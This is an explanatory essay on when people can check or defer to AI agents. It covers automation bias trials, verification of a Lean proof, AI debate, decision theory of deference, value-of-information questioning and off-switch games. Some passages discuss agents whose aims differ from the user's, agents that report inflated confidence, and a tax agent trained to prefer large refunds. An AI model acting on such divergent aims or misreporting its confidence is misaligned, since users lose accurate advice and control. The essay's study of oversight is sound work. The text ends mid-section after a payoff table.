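The physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better by ignoring the model altogether. Some of the difference may have arisen because the group given flawed advice lacked good advice in three cases, rather than because the bad advice misled them.

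*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compares physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with physicians who did not. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Physicians who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. As the 40% figure illustrates, some errors are easy for both doctors and models to make, so a person who agrees with a wrong answer has not necessarily relied on it.

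Lay people may also not know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are all now old, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

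The models therefore had most of the knowledge, but the users' decisions did not reflect it. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Newer models may ask better questions.

### What makes checking cheaper than doing?

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone with a calculator program can check them by multiplying. Much of an agent's work is harder to check. In a study that Felder and colleagues cite, programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an AI's suggestions.

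A check is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose each line of the return has a 6% chance of an error that would cost the owner $500. An accountant finds 95% of errors and charges $60 a line. That check is worth 0.06 × 0.95 × 500 = $28.50, so she should not pay for it. If she compares the line with her records instead, she finds only half the errors, but it takes $5 worth of her time. That check is worth $15. If she has reason to believe that a particular line has a 30% chance of an error, the accountant's check is worth $142.50 and she should pay for it. Cheap checks are therefore useful on most lines, and expensive ones on those that already look doubtful.

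She can also test the agent on a case where she knows the answer, such as last year's return if an accountant prepared it. Or she can change one fact and see whether the result changes as it should. If she tells the agent that she never used the van for business, the deduction for it should disappear.

Tests are less useful when the agent writes them. In *Position*, an argument for designing coding agents around their users, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent that has misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding in its code and its tests, so the user has to check both. Wang, Yang and colleagues also consider tests poorly suited to users without technical knowledge and prefer evidence such as previews and interactive summaries.

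Few researchers report using formal tests. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers of using AI for a programming task in 2025. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to check it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the method they used. The accounts were short recollections, so they may leave out some checks. Running code shows only that it runs, so this check can miss errors such as label leakage, which don't stop a model from running.

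Spot checks have limits too. Suppose the owner has an accountant check 20 of the 50 lines at random, and the accountant recognises any error in those lines. A return with one error would still pass 60% of the time, and a return with five errors would pass about 7% of the time. A clean result therefore makes it unlikely that the return has many errors, but it is weak evidence that there are none.

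Repeating the work independently can show her where to look. She could give the same documents to an agent from another vendor, without showing it the first return, and compare the two returns. If each agent gets 10% of lines wrong, half of these errors might come from misreadings that the two share, while the other half are independent and lead to different wrong figures. The agents would then disagree on about five of the 50 lines, which she could take to an accountant, and the first agent would be wrong on about half of those. About 5.5% of the lines where the agents agree would still be wrong, so agreement would only roughly halve the error rate.

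*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a similar idea with 72 physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations. But the researchers planted the errors, so the three models had no particular tendency to share them. The models would probably help less with ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they may also make.

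### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do nearly all the checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The first version was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully. Nobody needed to, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

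A proof in Lean consists of definitions, a statement and a chain of steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or how persuasive they sound. The reader therefore no longer needs to judge the author's expertise, which is the main difficulty in Goldman's problem. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Rubinstein also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

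Readers still have to verify that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis is that whenever the function equals zero, the real part of the input is ½, except at the known zeros, which are the negative even numbers. The Lean statement takes only a few lines, but it relies on definitions elsewhere, including that of the zeta function. A small mistake can make the statement trivial. If it covered only zeros whose real part was both below 0 and above 1, it would cover none, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of it that left the Riemann hypothesis unproved.

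Readers also need to confirm that the proof rests only on the standard axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes extra assumptions and unfinished steps. Finally, readers have to trust the kernel, though running the proof through separately written checkers makes an undetected fault less likely. This still takes some expertise, but far less than finding the proof or following it.

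The owner could divide the work on her return in a similar way. Ordinary tax software can recalculate the totals and check that figures carry over correctly between forms. She could ask the agent for a single page listing every fact and assumption behind the return, such as "the van was used only for business", and check that page herself. Felder and colleagues built a planning tool for coding agents on a related principle. It sets out assumptions so that developers can challenge them one by one. The 16 developers in a trial reported greater control than with ordinary plans and made more comments about what the software should do, but they also spent longer on the review.

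The choice of tax rules cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. US law requires a business deduction to be "ordinary and necessary", and no kernel can confirm that an expense meets this standard, because that depends on judgment about the facts. The owner needs other help with such questions.

### Opposing arguments before a less informed judge

One proposal is to have two AI systems argue against each other while a person with less knowledge decides which is right. The hope is that the person can spot a bad argument more easily when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws. The debate would also provide the exchange that Goldman's first kind of evidence requires, in which each side has to answer the other.

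*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges could answer questions about short stories they could not read. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, which suggests that, in this setting, it was easier to argue well for the right answer than for the wrong one.

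The 28-point gap for human judges includes whatever they learned from the genuine quotations, so it does not measure the value of opposition alone. The models are also old, and more capable ones might be better at defending a false answer. One debater always had the right answer, which is the biggest difference from the owner's situation. If two tax agents misread a rule in the same way, neither may ever bring up the error in a debate.

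She could still try it on a large deduction by having one agent argue that the rules allow the deduction and another that they don't, and requiring both to quote the IRS guidance they rely on. She could then open the guidance and check whether the quoted words are there, which requires no knowledge of tax law. If one agent's main quotation was missing or came from a passage about a different kind of expense, she would have a good reason to doubt its case. If both agents' quotations were accurate and relevant and she still couldn't tell which agent was right, she would at least have a precise question for an accountant.

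## When is it rational to let a better-informed agent decide?

Suppose the shop owner has good reason to think her agent knows far more tax law than she does. She could adopt its opinion on each deduction as her own, let it make the decisions, or treat its opinion as one piece of evidence among others. Philosophers study these choices as forms of deference, which means letting another's opinion replace or guide one's own. Much of their work concerns ideal reasoners, but it shows what the owner would have to believe about the agent for each choice to make sense.

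### Adopting the expert's opinion

The simplest principle of deference is called Reflection: once you learn the expert's opinion, adopt it. Let π stand for your probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Then for any claim A and any set of probabilities ρ,

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A).

The left side is the probability you give to A on learning that the expert's probabilities are ρ. If you reflect a weather service and learn that it puts the chance of rain at 70%, you also put it at 70%.

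*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the owner wants to defer to whichever of two accountants, Ben and Carla, knows more about vehicle deductions. Ben is the expert, but he is only 80% sure that he is. If the owner learns that Ben is the expert, she should be 100% sure of it. But Reflection also requires her to adopt all of Ben's opinions, including his 80% confidence that he is the expert, and she can't do both. Under Reflection, she could defer only to experts she was certain had no such doubts.

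A common repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

This solves the problem with Ben, who would then be 100% sure too. But it also permits deference to people who are always wrong. In an example by Dorst and colleagues, either a or b is true, you think them equally likely, and the "expert" gives only a 20% probability to whichever is true. The expert's opinions therefore depend on which is true, so anyone who learned what those opinions were could work out the answer. You and the expert would then agree, which satisfies New Reflection. Yet if you let this expert bet for you on a or b, you would lose every time.

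### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They assume the expert wants what you want, so that only your opinions differ.

An expert can pass this test despite some self-doubt. Suppose again that you think a and b are equally likely, but this expert assigns a 90% probability to a if a is true and an 80% probability to b if b is true. Either way, the expert is closer to the truth than you are. On a bet that wins or loses $1, you would expect to break even on your own, while the expert would win every time. The table compares the three principles.

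| Probability the expert gives to whichever is true | Reflection | New Reflection | You would let the expert decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Yes | No |
| 90% if a, 80% if b | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can go through every possible decision to apply this test, but Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on opinions, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

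your estimate of X, on learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

If the owner totally trusts her agent and learns that it expects a refund of at least $2,000, she should expect at least $2,000 herself. Likewise, if she learns that it expects at most some amount, she should expect at most that amount. In both cases, her estimate can still differ from the agent's.

The condition has to cover quantities as well as claims that are true or false. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which you trust the expert on every claim but would be wrong to let the expert decide whether you take a bet. You give three possible outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and the bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively, so you expect to lose 0.26 by taking it. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions, but the bet has an expected gain of at least 0.3 under each, so you know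 in advance that the expert would take a bet you think is bad. Similarly, an owner could trust her agent about whether the rules allow each deduction without trusting its estimate of her total tax.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people expect their best score when they report what they really think. Every measure matters because different measures give weight to errors in different ranges, and those ranges matter for different decisions. Dorst and colleagues show that you can expect an expert to beat you on the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared gap between a probability and the truth, and still have reason not to trust them on some claims. A good average score on a benchmark is therefore not enough to justify letting an agent decide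 everything.

Total Trust also limits how experts can express self-doubt. Their opinion has to lie between what they would think if they were sure of being the expert and what the other candidates think. Suppose Ben would give a deduction a 90% chance if he were sure he knew more than Carla, who gives it 60%. Since he is unsure, Ben can reasonably say 84%, but if he says 95%, the owner should not let him decide everything for her.

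### Deference on a single subject

Most experts deserve deference on only some subjects. A weather forecaster, for example, deserves it on tomorrow's rain but not on taxes. Limiting deference to certain subjects has a surprising consequence, which an example with a forecaster called Alice illustrates.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 40% chance of rain on any given day. Alice always forecasts 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. The table shows what the owner expects over 100 days.

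| Alice's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Chance of rain, given the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The owner does not reflect Alice, because a forecast of 75% raises the owner's probability only to 70%. But she totally trusts Alice about rain. If all she learns is that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, her probability becomes 27/36, or 75%. If all she learns is that the forecast is at most 25%, her probability becomes 13/64, or about 20%.

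Now suppose the owner can hire a stall each day to sell umbrellas. If she hires it, she makes money if it rains and loses money if it doesn't. The next table shows her expected profit over 100 days for three sets of stakes.

| Gain if it rains / loss if dry | Owner decides without Alice | Alice decides | Owner hears Alice, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 / $30 | $1,000 | $1,620 | $1,620 |
| $50 / $50 | $0 | $900 | $900 |
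| $28 / $72 | $0 | $108 | $168 |

Letting Alice decide is never worse for the owner than deciding without her, whatever the stakes. But the owner can sometimes do better by using Alice's forecast to make the decision herself. Suppose that hiring the stall gains her $28 if it rains and loses her $72 if it doesn't, so it is worth hiring only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Alice would hire it when she forecasts 75%. The owner knows that it rains on only 70% of those days, so she would hire it only when Alice is certain of rain. Even when someone knows more than you about a subject, you can improve on their opinion by combining it with what you know about them.

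This can happen even if Alice has no doubts about her own expertise. Being willing to let an expert without such doubts decide everything does amount to Reflection, but "everything" includes decisions about the expert's own forecasts. Suppose the owner could hire the stall only on days when Alice forecasts 75%. Alice would hire it every time, and the owner would expect to lose $2 a day. The owner would let Alice decide about rain in general but not about rain on those days. Dorst and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example. They prove that trusting an expert about a single quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate about it, but leave open whether trusting an expert on a subject always means being willing to let them make decisions on it.

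The gain from combining opinions is often small. With the $28 and $72 stakes, it is $60 over 100 days, or 60 cents a day. If the time the owner would spend listening to the forecast and thinking about it is worth more than that to her, she should let Alice decide. The same trade-off applies to a tax return with 50 lines. Correcting the agent's confidence may be worthwhile for a large deduction whose probability is close to the owner's threshold, but on most lines the correction would not change what she does.

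### When the agent wants something different

The theory so far assumes that the expert shares the user's aims. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend it to AI agents whose aims may differ from the user's. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, a person should be willing to let an agent make every decision for her only if, once she learned what it believes and wants, she would agree with it about which of any two acts is better. They think this condition is rarely met.

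Much less is required for it to be rational to let an agent decide on just one kind of problem. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and a person can take what is inside or leave the box shut. By herself she would always open it and gain $2 on average. The agent learns one amount that is not in the box, so if it shared her aims, she would gain $2.33 on average by letting it decide. But half the time it values opening the box $4 more than she does, and the other half $3 less. Letting this agent decide gains her only $1.92 on average, so they conclude that she should choose for herself. If its aims were a little closer to hers, she would do better to delegate.

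An agent whose aims differ from the user's can also be worth using if it finds opportunities that she can't. In another example, a person has access to three boxes and gains $0.67 per box on average by opening only those worth opening. An agent with the same aims and beliefs can reach two more boxes, both good, and averages $1.90. If it charged her $1 a box, it would no longer be acting purely in her interest, but she would still come out ahead. Similarly, a tax agent that finds deductions the owner has never heard of could be worth using even if it is somewhat more aggressive than she would like. Herrmann and colleagues add that wider reach can also do harm, because the extra options include worse ones.

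A user could learn by trial and error when to delegate. This works best when the stakes are low and the problem comes up often, so it is poorly suited to a yearly tax return.

### Should an authority's opinion replace your own reasons?

Philosophers also disagree about what you should do with your own reasons when you hear from someone better informed. According to preemption, a view Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the authority's opinion replaces your reasons, which you still have but no longer count. According to the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and others hold, the authority's opinion is more evidence, perhaps very strong, to weigh with the rest.

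The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the owner on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the agent will be right on 27 of those. If the owner always follows the agent, she gets 90 right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80. Giving her own opinion any weight seems only to lower her score toward 70.

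But the argument works only if the owner can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. An agent can be better on average and still be worse on some topics, as in the earlier example of an agent that is better on tax rules and worse on events in the shop. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes expertise, which covers a broad field, from authority, which is more fine-grained. A defender of preemption can therefore reply that the agent was never an authority on the shop. This reply saves the principle, but the owner still needs her own evidence to work out where the agent's authority ends.

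Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the agent has already used the owner's evidence. Suppose the agent gives a deduction a 60% chance of being allowed, and the owner has a letter that is three times as likely to exist if the deduction is allowed as if it isn't. If the agent hasn't seen the letter, the total evidence view gives the right answer, and her odds should rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. If she uploaded the letter and the agent took it into account, preemption is right and she should keep the 60%, because adjusting it would count the letter twice.

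Users also have reason to give their own opinion some weight when they are unsure that the agent knows better. Suppose the owner is 80% sure that the agent is the better judge of a question. The agent gives a deduction a 90% chance of being valid, and she would give it 40% on her own. One simple method is to weight the two estimates by her confidence in the agent, which gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. As she becomes more certain that the agent knows better, the result approaches the agent's 90%, which would be full preemption.

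### Lange's case for deference with exceptions

Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He starts from a definition of an epistemic authority (an authority on what to believe) as someone you correctly take to be able and willing to help you find the truth in some field, because they are much better placed to find it than you are. On this definition, an authority must be better placed than you and helpful, but need not have beliefs or intentions.

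He then argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities. They already give useful advice, outperform human experts in some narrow fields, and can detect patterns in data that no person could. Users often can't follow how the systems reach their results, but laypeople are in much the same position with human experts. If such systems are authorities, the track-record argument seems to apply especially strongly to them, since they don't get tired and can improve quickly.

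Lange rejects that conclusion because he thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI. One objection is that it encourages uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, but an AI system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Another is entrenchment, in which people in a community with bad authorities stay trapped because preemption requires them to set aside the reasons that might make them doubt those authorities. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what people read, and Lange thinks they lack the signs of failure that human experts show, such as hesitation or incoherence. He also objects that users would give up their own reasons and, if the system returns only a verdict, receive no others.

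He therefore defends a total evidence view, on which users add an AI system's output to their other reasons. In practice, users should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations. The examples in the table apply these situations to the shop owner.

| Reason to withhold deference | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has been validated | The vendor has tested the agent only on returns without a business |
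| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | Tests show that the agent often gets medical expenses wrong |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | An accountant rejects a deduction |
| The user has evidence the system probably did not consider | The owner knows about the weekend errands |

Lange sees three advantages in this account. Experts who look for exceptions will keep more of their skills. The account also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since people can catch errors a system misses. Finally, it explains why distrust can be reasonable when a system's reliability is unproven.

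The four situations make a sensible checklist, but the rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. When none of the four applies, the user defers, and her own reasons don't affect what she believes. A defender of preemption could accept the same exceptions as cases in which the system has lost its authority. A full total evidence view would also let her own opinion shift her confidence a little in ordinary cases, as in the 80% example.

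Some of his objections also apply better to older systems that return only a verdict than to language model agents. An agent can explain its choice of rule, and it sometimes hedges or contradicts itself. These signs are of some use, though the experiments on wording and explanations found them weak. Lange also suggests that AI systems work free of economic pressure, which may reduce conflicts of interest. That is doubtful for a tax agent whose vendor benefits from large refunds.

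The user also has to notice when an exception applies. The owner can easily spot a disagreement with her accountant, but she may not know what the vendor tested, or whether the agent considered a fact she mentioned in passing. The page of facts and assumptions described earlier would show her whether the agent had considered that fact.

Few current systems meet Lange's standard for an authority. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to detect the four situations. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job and go through clinical trials. Tax agents probably fall short, because so many returns in DAPLab's test contained errors, but an agent might qualify for particular kinds of lines on a return where its record is much better.

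### Does an authority need to understand?

Some philosophers deny that a good record could ever make an AI system an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine oppose the idea that people have a duty to rely on a system because its predictions are accurate. In the 2023 version, they argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. According to *New Publication*, a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich, they conclude that AI systems, including language models, can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart similarly thinks that AI can promote one kind of understanding in people but cannot have it.

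One reply, which Lange supports, is that deference depends on reliability, whether or not the system understands anything. He finds it very plausible that some AI systems already work as authorities, and he counts this against any definition of authority that requires beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the comparison between AI and experts was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think that one system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to the related demand that people trust an AI system's results only if its workings are fully transparent. He points out that purely human science also draws uncertain conclusions, so this standard may be unusually strict.

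The reply seems right about whether to let an agent decide, as far as the record goes. Total Trust concerns only how the agent's estimates relate to the truth, and an agent that understood nothing could satisfy it. But a record covers past cases, and the user has to decide about a new one. A person who understands why a vehicle deduction depends on business use can be expected to handle an unfamiliar vehicle sensibly. A model's abilities are less closely linked, as the experiments on what people expect of models showed, so its success on common cases is weaker evidence that it will handle rare ones. If the model does lack understanding, the owner has a reason to ask for test results on returns like hers, but not to ignore those results once she has them.

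Ferrario and colleagues think the right one to trust is a person who has learned to use an AI system well, because the two together can be both an expert and an authority. An accountant who works with an agent might be an example. But involving a qualified person does not guarantee this. In one trial, trained physicians did worse when some of GPT-4o's recommendations contained errors.

### What the theory takes for granted

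Dorst and colleagues explain when deference is rational given a user's opinion of the expert, but not how she can tell whether that opinion is accurate. Suppose the owner believes the table of Alice's forecasts, but it actually rains on 40% of days whatever Alice says. With $28 to gain and $72 to lose, the owner would lose about $1,150 over 100 days by letting Alice decide, even though deferring would be rational according to the theory. The owner first needs evidence about the expert of the kind Goldman describes, and getting it is most of the practical difficulty.

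What the expert tells her can also change her opinion of the expert. Philosophers discuss the case of a trusted doctor who advises a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. It is better for the patient to treat this advice as evidence about the doctor than to obey it, though preemption seems to imply obedience because the doctor's judgment replaces the patient's own. Suppose the owner is 99% sure that her agent is competent, and it tells her to deduct her family's groceries. A competent agent might give this advice once in 100,000 returns and a faulty one once in 100. The odds that the agent is competent then fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. So she can dismiss absurd advice even from an agent she had good reason to trust. This protects her only from errors she can recognise as absurd, and a wrong choice between two obscure rules would look normal to her.

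The theory also treats the expert as having a single, consistent set of opinions. Herrmann and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it rarely holds for AI systems, whose behaviour may depend on context. If an agent gives a deduction 80% when the owner asks one way and 55% when she asks another, it's unclear which figure she would be deferring to.

Finally, the theory concerns what experts think, which users usually know only from what experts say. Suppose Alice gets more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, so she announces 75% whenever she really thinks 25% or 75%. She will announce 75% on 82 days in 100, and it will rain on 34 of them. An owner who knows about this habit learns almost nothing from the announcement, which raises her estimate of the chance of rain only from 40% to 41%. An owner who takes it at face value, and who gains $28 if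 it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, would hire the stall on 88 days and lose more than $2,300 overall.

If Alice decided herself, using her real opinion and aiming for the owner's profit, the owner would still gain $108. Delegating to an expert requires shared aims rather than the honest reports that consulting requires. Delegating could therefore work better than consulting if an agent knows more than its wording conveys, as the experiments on internal confidence suggest it sometimes does. But the owner can't assume that the agent acts on its better information, because it may act on the same inflated confidence that it reports, or its training may have given it a preference for large refunds. In either case, the owner would do better to see its proposals before it files anything.

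## What should happen when the user knows something the agent does not?

An agent that knows the tax rules can still get the shop owner's return wrong, because only she knows about the weekend errands, the refunded deposit and how much she wants to avoid a letter from the IRS. The agent can ask her, act on its best guess, or prepare the work and wait for her approval. She may also volunteer information, and the agent must then judge how far to rely on her, since she can be mistaken too.

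### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes up the user's time, so an agent should ask it only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than that time is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this idea from decision theory into a rule for language model agents. The agent starts with a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. If U(θ, a) is the payoff from action a when the user wants θ, the value of acting now is the expected payoff of the best action:

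V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

The agent then considers a question q. Each possible answer y has a probability P(y) and would change the agent's belief to b_y, which might make a different action best. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do after hearing the answer:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

If the most valuable question is worth more than its cost c, the agent asks it, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts.

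Suppose an agent is booking a flight and thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the morning one and a 30% chance that she wants the evening one. The right flight is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Booking the morning flight now has an expected value of 0.7. Asking first would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.3. If the stakes were ten times as high, the gain would be 3. If each question reduces the value by 0.5, the agent should ask only in the high-stakes case. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would treat both cases alike, because it is 70% confident in each.

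How well the rule works depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Suppose a tax deduction is valid only if the owner used the van purely for business, and claiming it gains her $300 if it is valid and costs her $500 if it isn't. An agent that thinks there is a 70% chance that it is valid can expect $60 from claiming it now. If the agent asks first, it will claim only when she says yes, which is worth 0.7 × 300 = $210, so asking is worth $150. But an agent that is 99% sure expects $292 from claiming now and $297 from asking first, so it values asking at $5. If the real chance is 70%, its overconfidence makes it skip a question worth $150.

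Also, the agent can only ask about possibilities it has considered. If it hasn't considered that part of the December payment might have been a deposit, the rule assigns no value to asking about deposits.

### How well does the rule work?

Dong and colleagues used a language model for every step. It stated the probabilities, proposed questions and predicted how a user would answer them. They tested the rule on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old:

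- In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals.
- In a medical version of the game, it chose among 15 diseases, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. A right answer was worth ten times as much as in the animal game.
- In a flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer.
- In an online shop, it had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

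The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues report no tests with live users and name research with them as a next step.

In one condition that combined the animal and medical games, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold. Asking as many questions as the games allowed scored slightly higher, at 14.40. The scores match a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the rule used about 126 questions and asking the maximum used 210. Each question subtracted only 0.01 from the score, so the extra ones made little difference. When the deduction was 0.05, the rule scored 9.07 and asking the maximum scored 6.00.

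Confidence alone is a poor guide to when an agent should stop asking questions, as one diagnosis shows. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there. Under the rule, the value of another question was 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent kept asking. By the thirteenth question, it had changed its diagnosis to constipation.

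The rule did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored zero. The model's estimates of how much information the answers would provide may have been too high.

### Asking first or correcting later

An agent can also find out what the user wants by acting and letting her correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to the calculation. Suppose answering a question and making a correction in the flight example each reduce the value to the user by 0.1. The table shows the value of booking the morning flight at once and of asking first.

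| After a wrong booking | Book now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't change it | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The user always notices and corrects it | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| The user notices half the time | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Booking first is better if the user always notices mistakes, because she has to step in only 30% of the time. If she often misses them, the agent should ask. The shop owner would spot a misspelled business name on her return, but she might not notice that the agent had counted the refunded deposit as income. The agent should therefore ask about the deposit, even though she could in principle correct the mistake.

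Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their agent, built on a model from 2024, satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Part of the new agent's advantage came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without these examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about an eleventh as many questions.

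They also gave agents ambiguous questions to answer. An agent with the new method asked less when users could correct its answer, while agents with the other methods asked more. More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and seems to have spent the extra effort answering its own interpretation of the request. A language model played the user in all these tests, and human reviewers agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

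Another approach is to train a model to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the right answer. Separately, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

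After this training, a small model asked about 87% of ambiguous questions on financial tables and 26% of clear ones. When the researchers prompted the same base model to choose between asking and answering, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. But only about 16% of the questions in the data were ambiguous, so in 100 questions the trained model would ask for clarification about 14 times when it was needed and 22 times when it wasn't.

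GPT-4o played the user in this study, with access to the exact intended meaning of the question. A real user may not know what the agent needs, or may give a vague reply. The model also gets the same reward for asking about a $5,000 deduction as for asking about a $5 one, so the training doesn't teach it to take the stakes into account.

### Who should make the final decision?

An agent can propose an action and wait for approval instead of asking for a fact. Researchers study this choice with assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff but at first only the person knows what she wants. In the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), the assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action. The assistant never loses by waiting, because the person knows everything it knows and her own preferences.

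Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when the user and the agent each know something the other does not. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff for not running the code is 0, and the payoffs for running it are as follows.

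| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

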